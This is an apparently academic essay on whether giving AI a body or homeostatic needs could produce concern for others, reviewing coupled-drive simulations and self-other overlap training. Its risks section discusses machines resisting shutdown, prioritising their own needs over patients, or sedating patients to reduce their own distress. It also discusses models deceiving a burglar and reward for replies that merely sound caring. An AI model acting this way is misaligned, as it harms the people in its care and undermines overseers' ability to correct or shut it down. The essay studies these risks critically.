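None of these studies gave the same models matched questions about beliefs and bodily feelings. Tests of beliefs have included models from September 2026, while the emotional intelligence tests used models from January 2025 or earlier, and the study of pain used GPT-4 in April 2024. Any difference in results could therefore be due to the age of the models as easily as the subject of the questions.

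A fairer test would ask about beliefs and bodily feelings in the same story. Suppose Priya has been carrying boxes up four flights of stairs since eight in the morning, and someone repaired the lift at ten without telling her. Researchers could ask a model whether she knows that the lift works and how tired her legs are at noon. The two kinds of question would need to be equally difficult for people, because otherwise a lower score on tiredness might only mean that those questions were harder. Researchers would also need reports of tiredness from people who had done similar work. Such data may be scarce, since few researchers have studied how well people detect bodily states in others.

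For pain, researchers could give models all three versions of the same injury and compare each estimate with the injured person's own rating. They could also give the same material to people who have never felt pain, to see whether models make similar mistakes. A model that underestimated pain only in the silent videos would resemble those people. A model that also underestimated it when faces were shown would have a different problem, perhaps with its vision.

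Researchers could then try to correct the mistakes by training one copy of a model on thousands of videos of accidents, each with the victim's pain rating, and giving another copy a simulated body whose condition it had to regulate. If the first copy matched people's accuracy on injuries it had never seen, accurate judgements of pain would not require a body. If only the second copy improved, Kadambi and colleagues' argument would have much stronger support than it has now.

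## Would a body, or something like one, make an AI care about others?

An AI could accurately estimate how much pain a worker feels from his crushed fingers and still tell him to finish unloading the van. The estimate requires only cognitive empathy. Some researchers think a machine will have empathic concern, which here means wanting to spare him the pain, only if the machine itself can come to harm.

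### Understanding without concern

Psychopathy is the standard human example of understanding others without caring about them. Campos and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that psychopathic people can explicitly recognise others' distress but have weaker automatic and bodily reactions to it.

Only some psychopathic traits fit the popular image of the psychopath as an expert reader of minds. In the survey by Campos and colleagues, people who scored high on boldness, which includes social dominance and calm under stress, reported more cognitive empathy and less affective empathy. People who scored high on meanness reported less of both, which may be because they understand others less well or because they don't try to.

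Psychopathic people tend to lack both affect sharing (feeling what others feel) and concern for others. The lack of one need not cause the lack of the other, so psychopathy doesn't show why someone can recognise suffering and not care.

In the University of Southern California article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable suggests that AI is sociopathic by nature because it feels nothing for anyone. This comparison overlooks motive. Psychopathic people harm others largely because they want things for themselves, such as money or status. A system with no needs lacks that motive as well as concern for others, so giving it needs could make it more like a psychopath unless something else made it care.

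### Concern without shared feeling

Caring about others may not require sharing their feelings. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing feelings is a poor guide to helping, because it draws people to one visible sufferer and away from larger numbers they can't picture. He recommends compassion instead, which means caring about people without taking on their suffering. A father can comfort a daughter who is frightened of thunder without being frightened himself, and he will probably do it better than if he shared her fear.

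Research on training partly supports Bloom. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained women to share the suffering of people in films, and the films then upset them more. After the women took a second course in which they learned compassion, they felt less distress and more positive emotion. This suggests that concern doesn't have to copy what the other person feels. But this compassion is still a feeling, so the result doesn't suggest that something without feelings could have concern. A person's own capacity for pain may also contribute to helping, since people who had taken a placebo painkiller put less effort into sparing someone else shocks.

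### Giving a machine something to lose

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes machines that regulate their own internal condition, as living things do. Man and Damasio think self-preservation should be such a machine's overriding goal, and that this regulation, called homeostasis, could give it a source of motivation and something equivalent to feelings. Soft robotics could help, because engineers can now make flexible materials that detect damage to themselves.

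A machine like this would care about itself, but it would need a further reason to care about anyone else. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), Man and Damasio supply that reason by adding a rule to feel empathy alongside the rule to feel good. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must act as if it were itself helped or harmed whenever someone else is. In the design Crable describes, good actions stabilise the variables that represent the machine's health, and undesired actions destabilise them. The developers would still have to decide which actions are good.

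Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that an AI needs to be vulnerable in order to be fully empathic. A later paper tries to explain how vulnerability could lead to care without a separate rule. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, describe agents that the world can damage and that can die, meaning that they can enter a state from which nothing they do makes any difference. To stay away from that state, an agent should keep its options open. The technical term is empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions can influence what happens next. If chance plays no part and the agent can choose among *n* different outcomes, its empowerment in bits is:

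empowerment = log₂ n

A robot that can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. A dead robot has one possible outcome, so its empowerment is zero. If a colleague can unlock another eight rooms for the working robot, its empowerment rises to 4 bits, which gives it a reason to keep the colleague in good condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, since it can't fully control its own body either.

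This explains why a robot might look after a useful colleague, but not why it would look after the sedated burn patient, who can do nothing for it. The nurse who took care over his dressing was not protecting her own options. The argument also gets weaker as AI becomes more capable, because a system that can manage without people has less reason of this kind to protect them. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit their claim to agents that depend on one another enough, but people would most need a machine to care when it doesn't depend on them that much.

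They also describe a simulated agent that gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more. Nobody had told it to help. It was trying to keep its future as varied as possible, and it helped largely because the researchers had included the pet's states in that future. Giving the pet more options is also different from protecting its welfare, since a dog that can reach a motorway has more possible futures than one in a garden but is less safe.

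### An experiment with coupled needs

Kadambi and colleagues base part of their case on a simulation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). A longer version appeared as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). The simplest set-up imitates an experiment where capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't reach it. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, the Possessor either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes food, which restores the Partner's. Unless it has just received food, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

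The agents learn by reinforcement, which means that they repeat whatever earns reward. Here, reward comes from reducing a quantity called drive, *D*, which measures how far an agent is from its preferred state:

reward = β (D before − D after)

β is a constant that sets the scale. Drive is the negative logarithm of a number that represents how desirable the state is, 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so it is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Going from low to high therefore earns about 2.94, if β is 1.

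Yoshida and Man then changed what counted as the Possessor's drive. In the coupled conditions, it included half of the Partner's:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes and it earns 0. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which lowers its reward by 0.29 on average, so eating is better without coupling. With coupling, passing also earns the Possessor half of the Partner's 2.94, for a total of about 1.18, which makes passing better.

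| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner was hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner was hungry |

In two more complicated worlds, agents again learned to help only when their drives were coupled. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents moved freely, but an accident could immobilise either one, which then depended on the other to bring it food.

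The cognitive condition resembles psychopathy, in that the Possessor knew exactly how hungry the Partner was and did nothing about it. But this result is unsurprising, because passing food in the first simulated world could only reduce an uncoupled Possessor's reward. Yoshida and Man work this out from the rules before they run the simulation.

### Did the needs or the coupling do the work?

Every agent in these experiments had needs of its own, but some still let their partners starve, so having needs was not enough to produce helping. Coupling made the difference, and the researchers created it by writing the Partner's drive into the formula. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that extending the boundaries of the self makes care possible, but these agents did not extend their own boundaries.

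Nobody tested coupling without needs, though the formula suggests that it would work. An agent that never got hungry and earned reward only when the Partner's drive fell would get 1.47 for feeding a hungry Partner and nothing for eating. A thermostat keeps orchids warm without needing warmth itself, but few people would call that concern, and the same doubt applies to the coupled agents.

The experiment also can't separate affect sharing from concern. Yoshida and Man call coupling "affective empathy", but the Partner's hunger only changed what the Possessor was trying to achieve and didn't lower the Possessor's own energy. One could equally say the Possessor valued the Partner's welfare at half its own, which sounds more like concern.

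The accidents in the third world could have given an uncoupled agent a selfish reason to help, as Christov-Moore and colleagues would predict, because it might later need a rescuer. It still didn't help, but these agents gave almost no weight to the distant future. Each step further ahead counted for 1% less, and an agent could expect an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. A reward that far away counted for 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ of its full value, or about two billionths. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that plan for the long term.

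An agent's own needs could still help it work out what another agent needs. In another experiment, the Possessor could not see the Partner's energy directly, only an "expression" made of five numbers. Both agents' expressions depended on their energy in the same way. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, then used what it had learned to infer the Partner's energy. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five squares.

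| What the Possessor had | After learning to read expressions | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| The Partner's expression, but no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling to the Partner's estimated drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

This is close to Goldman's idea that people understand others by using themselves as a model. This method works here because the two agents are identical. A robot with a flat battery doesn't grimace, so it could not learn to read a human grimace this way. It would do better to learn from examples of human faces. Coupled agents also survived longer than uncoupled ones even when they had not learned to read expressions. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and have not explained it, but it again suggests that motivation is the main difference.

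### Robots that show or model empathy

Engineers have been building machines that respond to emotion since the 1990s. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) review this work and distinguish expressing empathy from feeling it. Most systems attempt only to express it. One virtual counsellor changed its words and expressions to suit the user, and people strongly preferred it to a neutral version or plain text. However, players found it odd when a game-playing character called MAX cheered after its human opponent won, though a version without emotions irritated them more.

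Other robots have internal states that function like feelings. Angelica Lim compares a low battery to hunger and an overheating motor to being too hot. A robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery is low, but nobody thinks it feels bad. Lim therefore proposes an artificial insula, named after the brain area that responds both to one's own pain and to someone else's. This central hub would classify every state of the robot's body as good or bad and use that classification to guide what the robot does.

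Lim and a colleague built a basic version that also learned from carers who praised, comforted or scolded it. Minoru Asada gave a robot a model of the nerves that carry pain and a simulated mirror system, so it could "catch" emotions from others, according to *Artificial consciousness*. These designs copy the structure that embodied simulation proposes. Lim and Yalçin don't claim that the designs produce real feeling, and think a table of bad states and matching behaviours would not be enough.

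A machine might also come to treat a body as its own. In *Embodiment without Body*, Ma defines a body as the boundary through which a system interacts with the world, which could be virtual. On this view, an AI has functional body ownership if it can tell its body from its surroundings, adapt when the body is damaged and perhaps protect it. Ma accepts that functional ownership may not lead to a feeling that the body is "mine".

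Neither kind of ownership is a reason to care about anyone else. A robot that pulls its arm away from a flame is protecting its own arm. The experiments on ownership illusions in humans did not measure concern for others.

### Risks of building a vulnerable AI

A machine with needs may put them first. In the food-sharing world, when both agents are hungry, a coupled Possessor gets an immediate reward of 2.94 for eating and only 1.47 for passing the food, so it has a reason to feed itself first. The researchers could reverse this by counting the Partner's drive at more than its full value, but then the agent's own needs would hinder its concern for the Partner rather than produce it. Kadambi and colleagues propose testing whether models keep their internal state stable even when this conflicts with a task. A high score would not be reassuring if the task were looking after a patient, because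 the model might protect its own state at the patient's expense.

Such a machine might also resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but think a powerful AI with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They also expect vulnerable agents to be cautious about anything irreversible, which could protect people from reckless decisions. But by their definition, nothing is more irreversible for an agent than its death, so the same caution gives it a strong reason to avoid a permanent shutdown.

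Sharing distress brings a different problem, because it can be ended by leaving instead of helping, an option some of Batson's participants had. Yoshida and Man's agents could not turn the coupling off, so the simulation could not show whether they would have done so if they could. A robot nurse that felt worse near people in pain might avoid the patients who needed it most. If it judged pain from faces, it could also feel better by sedating a patient until his face relaxed. Lim and Yalçin raise the more extreme possibility that a machine driven to reduce its own pain might try to eliminate the people who cause it.

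Coupling is also easy to reverse. If the Partner's drive counted at −0.5 instead of 0.5, the Possessor would gain from the Partner's hunger. A body would not prevent this, since something similar has happened with physical robots. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes a robot that helped another robot standing in for a human. A very simple change to the helper's logic made it compete with the other robot or act aggressively towards it.

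Finally, a machine that can suffer matters morally in its own right. Lim and Yalçin ask whether building one would amount to inflicting pain on it, and whether the benefits could justify that. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could create artificial consciousness. *Artificial consciousness* also mentions the idea of a conscious machine that doesn't suffer, modelled on Buddhist meditative states. It's unclear, though, whether such a machine would still be vulnerable in the way Damasio wants.

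Supporters of vulnerable AI face a difficult choice. If a machine's needs are only numbers that it keeps within limits, it doesn't suffer, but it doesn't share anyone's feelings either. If it feels its needs, it might share others' feelings, but its developers would be responsible for its pain. Concern for others that didn't depend on sharing their suffering would avoid at least part of this problem.

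### Training for concern without a body

The most direct method is to reward a model for helping people, which couples its reward to their welfare without giving it needs of its own. Developers already do something like this when they train models on human ratings of their answers. But raters see only the answer, so they may reward replies that sound caring over actions that help. Marek, for example, might give a high rating to a sympathetic message that never tells him to get his fingers X-rayed. Training on what happens to people afterwards would be better, but developers would need to find out what happened and decide how to measure it.

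Instructions alone seem less effective. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher, told Crable that chatbots easily took on antisocial personalities when prompted, but that strongly prosocial prompts made them "kind of neutral" instead of empathetic. Companies had already trained these models to behave well, which may have left less room for improvement. Prompting also gives a model a role to play, whereas training changes the model itself, so her result doesn't show that training would fail.

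Another approach tries to make a model treat others more as it treats itself. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues describe it in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They give a language model pairs of sentences that are nearly the same, except that one is about the model and the other is about someone else. They record the model's internal activity for each sentence as a list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and train the model to reduce the average squared difference between them:

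difference = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The idea is that a model which represents "what I want" and "what you want" in similar ways will find it harder to deceive people. In one test, the model knows which room contains the more valuable object, and a burglar asks it which room to go into. After the training, models lied to him much less often. This is evidence that they became more honest, but someone who cared about the owner might well have lied to the burglar.

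The method also has to preserve some distinction between self and other. A model needs that distinction to realise that Adu doesn't know where his flower is, and a model that confused a user's wishes with its own could misjudge both. The concern the method could create is also limited. Treating others as oneself makes a person kind only if she cares what happens to herself, and a language model may not care what happens to it. Supporters of homeostatic machines could say that having needs would make it care. But a developer can also train a model to value people's welfare directly, without first giving it a welfare of its own.

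To find out whether such training produces anything like concern, researchers would have to test the model in situations the training didn't cover. The training of Marek's model might not have included a case in which the user insists that he is fine, the delivery is late and stopping will cost him a day's pay. If the model still notices that he can't bend two of his fingers, and presses him to see a doctor, it is doing what a caring colleague would do. A model with a simulated body should have to pass the same test.
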